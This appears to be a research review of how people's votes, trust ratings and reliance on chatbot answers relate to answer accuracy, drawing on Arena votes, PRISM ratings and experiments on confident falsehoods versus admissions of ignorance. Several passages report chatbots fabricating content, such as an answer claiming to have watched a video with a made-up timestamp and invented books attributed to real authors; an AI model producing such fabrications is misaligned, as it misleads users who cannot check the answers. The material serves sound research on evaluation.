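# How well people's preferences among AI answers track the accuracy of those answers

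## How preference, trust and accuracy are measured and compared

AI companies and researchers collect many human judgements of chatbot answers. Visitors to comparison websites read two answers and vote for one. Paid raters score answers out of 100, and volunteers in experiments report how much they trust the answers they read. Developers use the results to rank models and train new ones. Researchers are increasingly studying how closely these judgements follow the accuracy of the answers, but they use similar names for several different measures.

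Suppose someone asks two chatbots when China holds its college entrance exam, the Gaokao. One correctly replies "7 and 8 June" and adds nothing else. The other gives a heading, a small table and a link, but wrongly puts the exam on the last weekend of June. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) reproduces a real answer from a voting site that makes this mistake. The answer gives the last Saturday and Sunday of June as the usual date, then lists 7 and 8 June for both 2023 and 2024. A table would not mislead people who already know the date, but they have little reason to ask, and everyone else must judge the answers by what they can see, such as the formatting.

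### Four things a study can record

A *stated preference* is what people say they want from AI answers in general. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people wrote for an imagined AI model in PRISM, a 2023 survey. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the instructions, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness, and some wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

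A *choice*, or vote, is the answer a person picks from two or more. The best-known source of votes is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the site behind the Gaokao example. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The *win rate* of an answer or a system is the share of its comparisons it wins.

A *trust rating* is a score on a fixed scale for how accurate or trustworthy an answer seems. Researchers usually treat trust as an attitude. *LLM or Human?* (2026) distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour, and from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. The timing of the rating also matters, because only a rating given before people learn whether the answer is correct shows what they could tell for themselves. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) had 5,151 people rate an answer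 both before and after they learned whether it was correct.

*Reliance* is whether a person adopts the AI's answer as their own, whatever they say about trusting it. It can be recorded as yes or no for a one-line answer, but longer text needs a formula. In the *PaperTrail* experiment (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026), NASA researchers edited a draft written by a language model, and reliance was one minus the proportion of words they changed, so an untouched draft scored 1. Ordinary chat logs are a poor substitute for such experiments because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but not most of their beliefs and later decisions.

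The same person can respond differently to each measure. For example, she might say in a survey that accuracy matters most to her, and vote for the one with the table when comparing the two Gaokao answers. She might then rate her trust in that answer at only 4 out of 7 because the date surprises her, and write 7 June in her calendar because a friend remembers that date.

Such splits appear in real data. The 26 researchers in the *PaperTrail* experiment used two interfaces, an ordinary one with source links and one that matched each claim in an answer to evidence in the papers. Their trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with the more detailed one, but their reliance hardly differed, at 0.73 and 0.75. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in reliance, and several participants edited little in the time they had. *Fostering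 Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar gap in a small think-aloud study, where participants saw the same questions in two parts of a session. Their confidence in their answers rose in 19 of 47 instances, and they changed the answer in 3.

The link between stated preferences and ratings is less clear. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 PRISM participants, who had rated the importance of seven qualities and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants gave being "factual and informative" an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, just below helpfulness. But the feature most strongly associated with their scores was length, which the survey had not mentioned. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher out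 of 100. People who considered a quality more important did not detectably give higher scores to answers with more of the text feature used as a proxy for it.

Chen and colleagues used the density of numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factuality, but it had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer. Results based on it therefore do not show that people who claim to value facts ignore them. When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by other participants' opinions of the model, stated priorities did line up with scores. Neither method involved checking whether the answers were true. There is still some reason to give choices more weight than stated preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an experiment on conveying preferences to AI agents, as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well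 as a written description did.

### Where the standard of accuracy comes from

To show that a person's judgement of an answer tracks its accuracy, a study needs a measure of the answer's accuracy that does not depend on that person. This measure usually comes from one of three sources.

An *answer key* is a list of correct answers fixed in advance. Grading with one is inexpensive and consistent, but a key can contain mistakes or go out of date, and it only covers questions with a definite answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for reliance on AI, which researchers can check against the truth in factual lookups but not in open-ended tasks, where no level of reliance is "correct".

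That restriction can lead researchers to measure accuracy on one task and approval on another. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with one instructed to put accuracy above agreement. On questions with an answer key, under repeated pressure to change its answers, the accuracy-first assistant ended up right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. In a separate study, people discussed contested policy questions, which had no answer key, with one of the assistants. They trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less on a five-point scale. The result shows that a system that keeps to correct answers under pressure can also be less liked. As Naveed and Fain say, it cannot show that people prefer less accurate answers.

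*Expert grading* can cover questions that have no answer key, but experts sometimes disagree. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SciArena*, a voting site where researchers compare answers based on scientific literature. When a second expert with a closely related background judged the same pair, the two agreed 82% of the time on average, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. These were votes on which answer was better, so they only suggest how far experts would differ on accuracy alone. Expertise is also narrow. Three members of the SciArena team reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community and could not assess 17 of them because the subject was unfamiliar. Experts also see an answer's tables and links, which may influence them as they may influence other readers.

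An *AI judge* is a language model that grades other models' answers, and it is the only practical way to grade hundreds of thousands of them. Fradkin and colleagues had GLM 5.2 score Arena answers from 0 to 10 on factual correctness, with instructions to ignore style, length and tone. The answer "3" for the cube root of 27 scored 10, the confused Gaokao answer scored 5, and an answer that claimed the model had watched a video and made up a timestamp scored 0. For creative prompts with nothing to verify, the judge scored internal consistency and how well the answer followed the instructions, so "accuracy" scores in such data partly measure those qualities instead of factual correctness.

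A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as GLM 5.2, but the agreement was concentrated at the top. Of the answers that GLM 5.2 placed in the middle band, Claude Opus 4.8 placed only 46% there. The two judges ordered the answers within a pair the same way 58% of the time counting ties, and 84% of the time when neither judge scored a tie. Their disagreements had no significant relation to length, tables or emoji. This is a good sign, although two models with a shared bias toward tables would also agree with each other.

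AI judges do worst on hard material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the judge JEV stayed within about three percentage points of GPT-6 on two standard test sets but fell behind on difficult questions of correctness. On the scientific answers in SciArena, the best judge Zhao and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When people's choices are scored against a judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs, people look less accurate than they are. Suppose people pick the correct answer in 70% of pairs and the judge does so in 85%. They will agree when both are right (0.70 × 0.85) or both are wrong (0.30 × 0.15), so people will score 64% instead of 70%. If the judge is misled by the same features of the answers as people are, agreement overstates people's accuracy.

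### Three meanings of "tracks accuracy"

Preferences can track accuracy in several ways. People may pick the correct answer when the other one in the pair is wrong, they may rate correct answers higher on average, or their combined votes may rank AI systems in order of accuracy. A study can find any of these without the others.

Average trust ratings can favour correct answers even when the wrong answer is rated higher in most pairs. For example, a person might give trust ratings to three pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. In one pair, the correct answer gets 7 and the wrong one 2. In each of the other two, the correct answer gets 4 and the wrong one 5. Correct answers average 5 and wrong answers 4, but if the person acted on the higher rating in each pair, she would be wrong two times out of three.

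Rankings can go the opposite way and look far better than the votes behind them. Say system X answers 80% of questions correctly and system Y 60%, independently of each other. Voters are nearly blind to this. When exactly one answer is correct they choose it 58% of the time, and otherwise they toss a coin. Only X is right on 32% of questions and only Y on 12%, which leaves 56% where the two are level. The win rate of X is therefore

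0.56 × 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.58 + 0.12 × 0.42 = 0.516.

The probability that X leads is about 63% after 100 votes, about 84% after 1,000 and above 99.9% after 10,000. More votes make the ranking almost certain, but each vote still gives almost no evidence about a single answer.

Fradkin and colleagues calculated the 58% from 67,321 Arena comparisons in which the AI judge had scored the two answers differently. It is the share won by the higher-scored answer, with a tie counted as half a win. Across 105 models, however, scores derived from votes alone were clearly higher for models that did better on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Those test results and two other traits of the models accounted for more than half of the variation in the vote scores.

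Collecting many votes makes a ranking precise by averaging out chance errors, but it doesn't remove biases, so the ranking may still not reflect accuracy. Suppose system Y also writes longer, better-formatted answers, and this lowers X's win rate by three percentage points, to 48.6%. With 10,000 votes, Y will almost certainly rank first even though it is less accurate.

### From votes to coefficients

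The standard tool for turning votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength β and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

Two sides with equal strengths each have a 50% chance of winning, and a side that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so Zhao and colleagues count each tie as half a win for each side.

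To find out what else sways the voters, researchers add features of the answers themselves, such as length or the number of citations. With z for the amount of a feature, the model becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\gamma(z_A-z_B)]}}$$

The coefficient γ measures how much one extra unit of the feature helps an answer win, with the strength of the systems and the other features in the model held constant. If two answers differ only by one unit of that feature, the model predicts that the answer with more of it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−γ). For small coefficients, this is approximately 50% plus 25γ percentage points.

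Fradkin and colleagues use a more complex version of this model, in which tastes vary between voters. For a voter with average tastes, an advantage still converts to a win rate in the same way. An answer with a perfect accuracy score has an advantage of 0.29 over an otherwise identical answer with a score of 7, and wins 57% of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation longer has an advantage of 0.39 and wins 60% of the time.

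A coefficient means little without its unit. "One standard deviation longer" depends on how much the answers in that dataset vary in length, so the same coefficient from two sites may not describe the same preference. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate and the model omits accuracy, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of accuracy, and voters who choose a long answer because it is right will appear to prefer length itself. Many analyses of votes omit accuracy because nobody graded the answers.

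### Calibration and discrimination

Some studies ask people how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers can judge these estimates on two separate measures. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If someone is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers they rate as 90% likely to be correct are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

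The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group b by its share of the N answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of ten answers, and seven of them are correct. All ten answers fall into one group, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so her calibration error is 0.2, in the direction of overconfidence. She also shows no discrimination, because she gave the wrong answers the same confidence as the correct ones.

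Suppose a more cautious reader trusts all ten answers at 70%. Her calibration error is zero, but she still has no idea which three are wrong. A third reader gives 90% to each of the seven correct answers and 60% to each of the three wrong ones. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, the worst of the three. His ratings are still the most useful for deciding which answers to use. A study that reports only calibration can therefore mislead, and a warning that makes people more cautious about every answer can improve their calibration without helping them spot any errors.

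Trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 can only be used to test discrimination, meaning whether people give correct answers higher ratings than incorrect ones, because a 5 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. Even percentages need an agreed meaning. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence percentages shown next to an answer. Some interpreted the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the proportion of the answer that was correct, and others as the proportion that came from the cited source. Several switched between these interpretations during their interview.

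### Preferences that are not there

All these measures assume that a vote or a rating expresses something the person thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on survey research. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of models on people's ratings.) In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they gave to the same questions at other times. Many of them apparently had no opinion and replied anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such replies are called *non-attitudes*.

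Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of response: preferences people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, artifacts of the measurement (as when a rater misreads the task), and genuine preferences. To test whether a preference is genuine, researchers can repeat the same item weeks later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the two answers. A genuine preference should stay the same. These checks don't detect when two raters understand "helpful" differently, because each can still be perfectly consistent.

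In PRISM, the same person sometimes scored an identical exchange more than once and gave it different scores. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and at 15. Of 44 such cases with a gap of at least 15 points, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings on requests with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

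The 44 cases were sampled because their scores clashed, so they do not show that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of each case. PRISM participants scored opening answers side by side, up to four at a time, so the same greeting may have received different scores depending on which answers appeared beside it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points, so their inconsistency would not cancel out in a large dataset as random responses would. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. They report that the pattern persists among people who passed attention checks, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. They leave open how common the problem is elsewhere and whether it harms the finished models.

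People who know a subject and compare substantial answers evidently have opinions to report. When the researchers in SciArena judged the same pairs of answers again after at least two weeks, they repeated their earlier verdict 94% of the time, although a choice between two answers is easier to repeat than a score out of 100.

A figure like Arena's 58% of votes for the more accurate answer could arise in different ways. Each vote might be slightly more likely to go to the more accurate answer. Or 16% of the votes might come from people who reliably recognise that answer, and the other 84% from people who have no view and pick at random. Showing voters the same pairs a second time would distinguish these explanations. People would repeat their own choice about 51% of the time in the first case and about 58% in the second, and a thousand repeated votes would be enough to see the difference.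 Arena's data can't show which explanation is right because it collects only one vote per prompt.

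## Experiments in which people knew which answers were false

Someone who picks the less accurate of two answers may have missed the error, or may have seen it and preferred the answer anyway. Votes don't show which, but an experimenter can find out by telling people what is false before they choose. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) did this with 300 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. Participants chose a confident falsehood over an admission of ignorance about 70% of the time.

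Many people say they want the opposite. In the PRISM instructions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, people quite often asked for an AI that admits uncertainty. If it has no answer, one person wrote, "don't make one up, just tell me that you don't know".

### The four experiments

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 to write all the answers in advance. Each participant saw five pairs of answers, side by side in random order, and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The task took about three minutes and paid 50 cents.

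In two of the experiments, people chose between a marked and an unmarked version of each answer. The unmarked version was ordinary ChatGPT text. In the marked version, bold underlined text was true, crossed-out grey text was false, and plain text was opinion or otherwise not factual. The instructions explained these marks. One group only had to choose a version. After each choice, another group also had to say whether a particular sentence was true, false or not factual, with only the version they had chosen still visible. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

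The other two experiments used questions about recent events that ChatGPT had no information about. One answer included an acknowledgment that ChatGPT might not have the information, and the other confidently gave false information. Participants read in the instructions that the answers differed in this way. Again, one group only chose an answer, and another also had to judge a sentence from the answer they had chosen, with the same delay for mistakes.

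| Options | Question afterwards | People | Picked the unmarked or false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked or unmarked text | No | 74 | 223 of 370 (60%) |
| Marked or unmarked text | Yes | 75 | 192 of 375 (51%) |
| Admission of ignorance or confident falsehood | No | 71 | 247 of 355 (70%) |
| Admission of ignorance or confident falsehood | Yes | 80 | 273 of 400 (68%) |

The paper's significance tests treat every choice as independent, although each person made five. In the worst case, where everyone chose the same way all five times, the 370 choices between marked and unmarked text would carry only as much information as 74 independent ones. The 60% preference for unmarked text would then no longer be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08), but the preference for falsehoods still would be (p ≈ 0.001 in both experiments).

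The paper also breaks the choices down by gender and education, but these tables are unreliable. One mislabels the 247 choices of the falsehood as choices of the admission, and the totals in others do not match the main counts.

### What the same people said about accuracy

Participants also rated several statements out of 5. In the group that only chose between a falsehood and an admission of ignorance, the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information averaged 4.11, and the one that it should provide information even if incorrect averaged 3.17. In the group with the extra question, the averages were 4.8 and 1.25. Some participants commented that an admission of ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more.

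Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food. But the ratings may be too unstable to support the comparison. One group's support for giving incorrect information was almost two points lower than the other's, yet both groups chose the falsehood about equally often. Judging sentences as true or false may have made people think about accuracy just before they gave their ratings, although the experiments did not test this.

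In the group that only chose, people's ratings of marking seem to conflict. They rated the importance of marking true and false sentences at 3.81, and their preference for answers with no marking at 3.74. They may have thought marking was valuable in principle but unpleasant to read. They may also have tended to agree with any statement put to them, a common problem in surveys.

### What the choices were about

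The marking experiments provide little evidence about whether people prefer accurate answers, because both versions contained the same falsehoods and differed only in layout. Participants commented that the marked version was more useful for checking facts and the unmarked one looked neater. Anyone who saw the two side by side learned from the marks which sentences were false, so they could choose the unmarked version without losing that information.

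The follow-up question gave people a reason, though a weak one, to keep the marks, and the preference for unmarked text nearly vanished. People who had kept the marked version answered correctly 74% of the time (136 of 183), compared with 70% (134 of 192) for those who had kept the unmarked one. With a 30-second penalty for a wrong answer, this difference is worth a little over one second of waiting per question.

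Participants may not always have known which statements were false, even though they had been told. The formatting of each sentence showed the correct reply, yet only 74% of replies were correct. Some people must have forgotten what the marks meant, ignored them or disagreed with them.

The same inattention probably doesn't explain the preference for falsehoods over admissions. People who chose the falsehood judged the sentence correctly in 232 of 273 cases, and people who chose the admission did so in 117 of 127. Some of them will have guessed, and with two possible replies a guesser is right as often as wrong. Subtracting the wrong replies from the right ones in each group corrects for this and leaves an estimated 191 informed choices of the falsehood and 107 of the admission, so the falsehood still accounts for 64% of informed choices.

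So most people who understood the situation picked the false answer, but what they meant by it is less clear. They had not asked the questions, had no use for the answers, and were paid the same whichever they picked. A false answer is also fairly harmless to a reader who knows it is false. Since the two texts were equally useless as information, people may have picked the one that looked more like an answer.

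The four experiments show that, when nothing is at stake, many people favor a full but false answer over an honest one with no content. None of the experiments offered a correct answer alongside a false one, so they cannot show that people prefer falsehood to truth, or even that people care little about the difference.

This still matters for feedback systems, because ChatGPT also asks its users to pick between two answers, and some may choose just as casually. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues suggest that a model could check people's choices for accuracy before developers train on them. They had GPT-4 repeat the experiments, playing people with the participants' demographic profiles. It picked the answer that admitted ignorance 71% of the time without the follow-up question and 87% with it, while the participants picked it 30% and 32% of the time.

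### Refusals compared with false answers

Earlier evidence from real votes was similar. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) related people's choices between chatbot answers to many properties of those answers, and found that people clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. Such votes are hard to interpret, though, because the competing answer may have been correct, and it is sensible to choose a correct answer over "I don't know".

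In the closest later test, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to every question, but each participant saw only one response per question, so no one saw the two answers side by side. For one group, the system always answered. For the others, it refused two or four times, either stating only that it was unable to answer or giving a short reason, such as having found conflicting information.

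People were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, correct answers averaged about 3.8 and false ones about 3.0. Refusals without a reason averaged 1.2. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 when the system refused twice, but only to 1.4 when it refused four times, and the latter increase was not statistically significant.

Nahar and colleagues' results, from newer models and a larger sample, support the finding that people would rather have a false answer than none. But the researchers did not tell participants which answers were false, so the study does not repeat the test with known falsehoods. Participants could tell to some extent, rating false answers about 0.8 points lower for accuracy than correct ones, but false answers still averaged about 3.1 out of 5. Many people were presumably satisfied with these answers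 because they half believed them.

People also had more reason to resent the refusals in Nahar and colleagues' study than the admissions of ignorance in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. A chatbot can't be expected to answer questions about events after its training, but Nahar and colleagues used questions with known answers, which a good system should be able to give.

Participants disliked individual refusals, but when they rated the system after all 18 questions on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, the five groups did not differ significantly. However, people who scored high on a short questionnaire measuring the need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, which suggests that the people most bothered by refusals may be among those who most need them.

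Refusals also did not make people trust the system's other answers more, despite what participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* had said about admissions of ignorance. People judged those answers no more accurate than the answers of the system that always replied. They were right in this experiment, because half the answers were false in every group. A real system that refused when it was unsure should make fewer errors in the answers it did give, and people might notice this over time.

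### When wrong answers cost money

If people tolerate false answers only because nothing is at stake, paying them for accuracy should change their behaviour. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five relevant experiments with 3,132 people, although these measured reliance instead of preference. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI whose advice was almost always wrong.

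In three of the experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing, so it was the better option for anyone who thought their answer was probably wrong.

When participants heard about the money only once, at the start, it had no significant effect on how often they declined. In the next experiment, participants saw a reminder before every question. Among those with access to the AI, the money then raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%. They also asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. When the advice appeared automatically, the money had a similar effect on declining, raising the share from 1% to 7%.

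Money therefore made people more careful, and the choices in *Fool Me, Fool Me* might also have shifted somewhat if false answers had cost participants money. But access to the AI had a much larger effect. With the same payments and reminders, people without the AI declined 41% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 8% and, on these figures, lost about six cents per question.

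However, the participants did not know they were choosing false answers. Nobody had told them that the advice was bad, the answers looked plausible, and the ten-cent incentive did not help them find out whether an answer was right.

### Errors that people did not notice

An older study shows that people can miss errors even when they are looking for them. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. That error rate is out of date, but the study also recorded how people judged the answers.

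Twelve programmers, most of them students, had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers had chosen eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Participants did not know which answers came from ChatGPT. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant completed about five questions, for a total of 56 pairs of ratings.

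The programmers failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. All of them had tested code from at least one answer, so lack of effort doesn't fully explain the misses. When Kabir and colleagues asked why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable and logical-sounding explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to missing errors in answers about it.

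The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. If they had picked among ChatGPT's answers without regard to accuracy, about 63% of their picks (five in eight) would have been incorrect, because that was the share of incorrect answers on offer. With only about 20 such picks, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that errors made an answer more attractive. The paper's percentages are also approximate, since 35% of its 56 pairs is not a whole number.

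The programmers' judgements followed accuracy to some extent. They chose the human answer 65% of the time and rated it higher for correctness, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT. Ten of the twelve said that correctness was a main reason for their preferences. Even with tools for finding errors, the programmers missed about two in five incorrect answers.

In everyday conversations, people have less reason to check answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale randomly sampled 50 conversations from PRISM and spent up to 30 minutes verifying each factual claim. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 conversations included responses with factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

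Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the conversations don't show why those users chose as they did. Other conversations in the sample show how much depends on the person. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. This user still cared about the truth but disagreed with the fact-checkers about what was true. Telling such a person which answer is false would not settle the matter unless they believed whoever was telling them.

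## How much accuracy counts in 128,000 votes between anonymous chatbots

People on Arena ask their own questions, so they have more reason to care about the answers than the paid participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* did. But nobody tells them which answers are wrong. Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 of the site's comparisons to estimate how much accuracy affects votes compared with length, formatting, tone and the model that wrote the answer.

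### How Arena collects votes

Arena picks two models at random and hides their names until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the rankings. New and leading models tend to appear more often than others, and the ranking formula reweights the votes to compensate, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

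Visitors can continue the conversation after voting. Two new models then take over, and both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. About 70% of the votes the site released in July 2025, when it was called LMArena, were the first in their conversation.

Arena excludes some votes from its leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, extra copies of the most common prompts, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

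Fradkin, Si and Zervas used English-language votes on answers from 105 models. The votes came from two public releases, covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. Visitors chose the answer on the left in 34% of comparisons and the one on the right in 35%, declared a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%. Of the prompts that a language model could sort by topic, 38% asked for information, 19% for writing, 16% for practical guidance and 13% for code.

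### Separating accuracy from length, style and model

The AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored factual correctness from 0 to 10. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong, made up, or misses the point of a factual question.

Fradkin and colleagues also recorded thirteen other features of each answer. They calculated length, readability and the amount of formatting directly from the text, and a second language model classified the tone and any hedging. The choice model then adds up what an answer has going for it:

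$$V=\delta_{\text{model}}+\sum_k \beta_k x_k-a\,L(s)$$

Here δ is the general appeal of the model that wrote the answer, each x is a feature such as length, and β is the value voters place on one unit of that feature. L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s instead of 10. The weight a is how much a particular voter minds inaccuracy, and it averages 1. If the voter doesn't reject both answers, the difference between the answers' totals determines each one's chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

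Because δ accounts for whatever people generally like about a model's answers, the other estimates depend on how each model's answers vary from one prompt to the next. For example, a usually accurate model sometimes makes a mistake, and a usually wordy one is sometimes brief. If the more accurate answers win more often than their length, style and model would predict, the formula attributes the difference to accuracy.

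L can take any shape as long as a lower accuracy score never helps an answer. The style coefficients have no such restriction, and they are only associations because nobody assigned length or formatting at random. A longer answer may cover more of the question, which a score for factual correctness wouldn't measure. The length coefficient therefore includes any preference people have for completeness.

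### When a worse answer wins

A perfect answer beats an answer scored 7 57% of the time, which means that scoring 7 instead of perfect lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.29. Scoring 3 lowers them by 1.3, and an answer scored 7 wins 73% of the time against one scored 3. Answers scored 0 almost never win, although fewer than 1% of answers scored that low and the estimate is imprecise.

One standard deviation of extra length, which is worth 0.39 and wins 60% of the time, means an answer roughly three times as long, because the model uses a logarithmic scale and the answers varied widely in length. A tenth of them had no more than 81 tokens (pieces of words) and another tenth had at least 1,700.

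Suppose one model gives a short, plain and perfect answer, and another gives an answer three times as long with a minor error that lowers its score to 7. The longer answer loses 0.29 for the error and gains 0.39 for its length, so it leads by 0.10 and should win 52% of the time. Including a table would add another 0.16, raising its lead to 0.26 and its expected win rate to 56%.

The table below repeats this calculation for other scores, for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt.

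| Score of the worse answer | Share of all answers | Chance of beating a perfect answer, all else equal | If also three times as long | If also longer and with a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | 47% | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 9% | 44% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | 4% | 43% | 52% | 56% |
| 6 | 5% | 40% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 3% | 38% | 47% | 51% |
| 4 | 9% | 32% | 41% | 45% |
| 3 | 3% | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| 2 | 7% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
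| 1 | 4% | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Extra length makes up for the errors in an answer that scores 7 for accuracy, and roughly offsets them at 6. A longer answer that also has a table is slightly more likely to win than lose even at 5, the score of the answer that got the usual date of the Gaokao wrong. Below 5, the errors reduce an answer's chance of winning by more than the length and table increase it.

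Most other features matter less. With length and accuracy held constant, an extra standard deviation of headers or list items adds 0.02 or 0.03, bold text adds 0.06, and emoji add 0.10. Tentative wording subtracts 0.10, so a cautious answer wins about 47% of the time against an equally accurate one that doesn't hedge.

### Why accuracy matters most and small errors barely matter

Fradkin and colleagues call accuracy the most valued attribute of an answer. This is compatible with the weak effect of small errors because most of the penalty for inaccuracy falls on the answers with the lowest accuracy scores. Going by the published distribution of scores, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across all answers, twice the 0.39 for length. But that spread comes mainly from the 15% of answers that score 3 or lower. Among the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.24, well below the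 figure for length.

Voters also seldom face a large gap in accuracy. In the roughly 109,000 comparisons that ended in a win or a tie, both answers had the same accuracy score about 38% of the time and fell in the same broad band (low, middle or high) about 68% of the time. When the bands differed, the answer in the higher band won 64% of the time, compared with 58% for the higher-scoring answer when the scores differed by any amount.

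A person who insists on accuracy might vote on style most of the time because both answers look about equally accurate. The estimates describe what sways votes in the pairs Arena shows, not how much people would give up for accuracy if they could see every error.

The type of prompt also matters. The penalty for inaccuracy falls to 0.58 times its usual size on prompts one standard deviation closer to the kind where long, heavily formatted answers win. A perfectly accurate answer to such a prompt beats one rated 7 for accuracy only 54% of the time. A different change in prompt type, also of one standard deviation, raises the longer answer's win rate from 60% to 66%.

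### How much voters differ

In the main version of the model, 16% of users give judged accuracy no weight, while the user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. Even that user would pick the longer answer with a table and a score of 7 slightly more than half the time.

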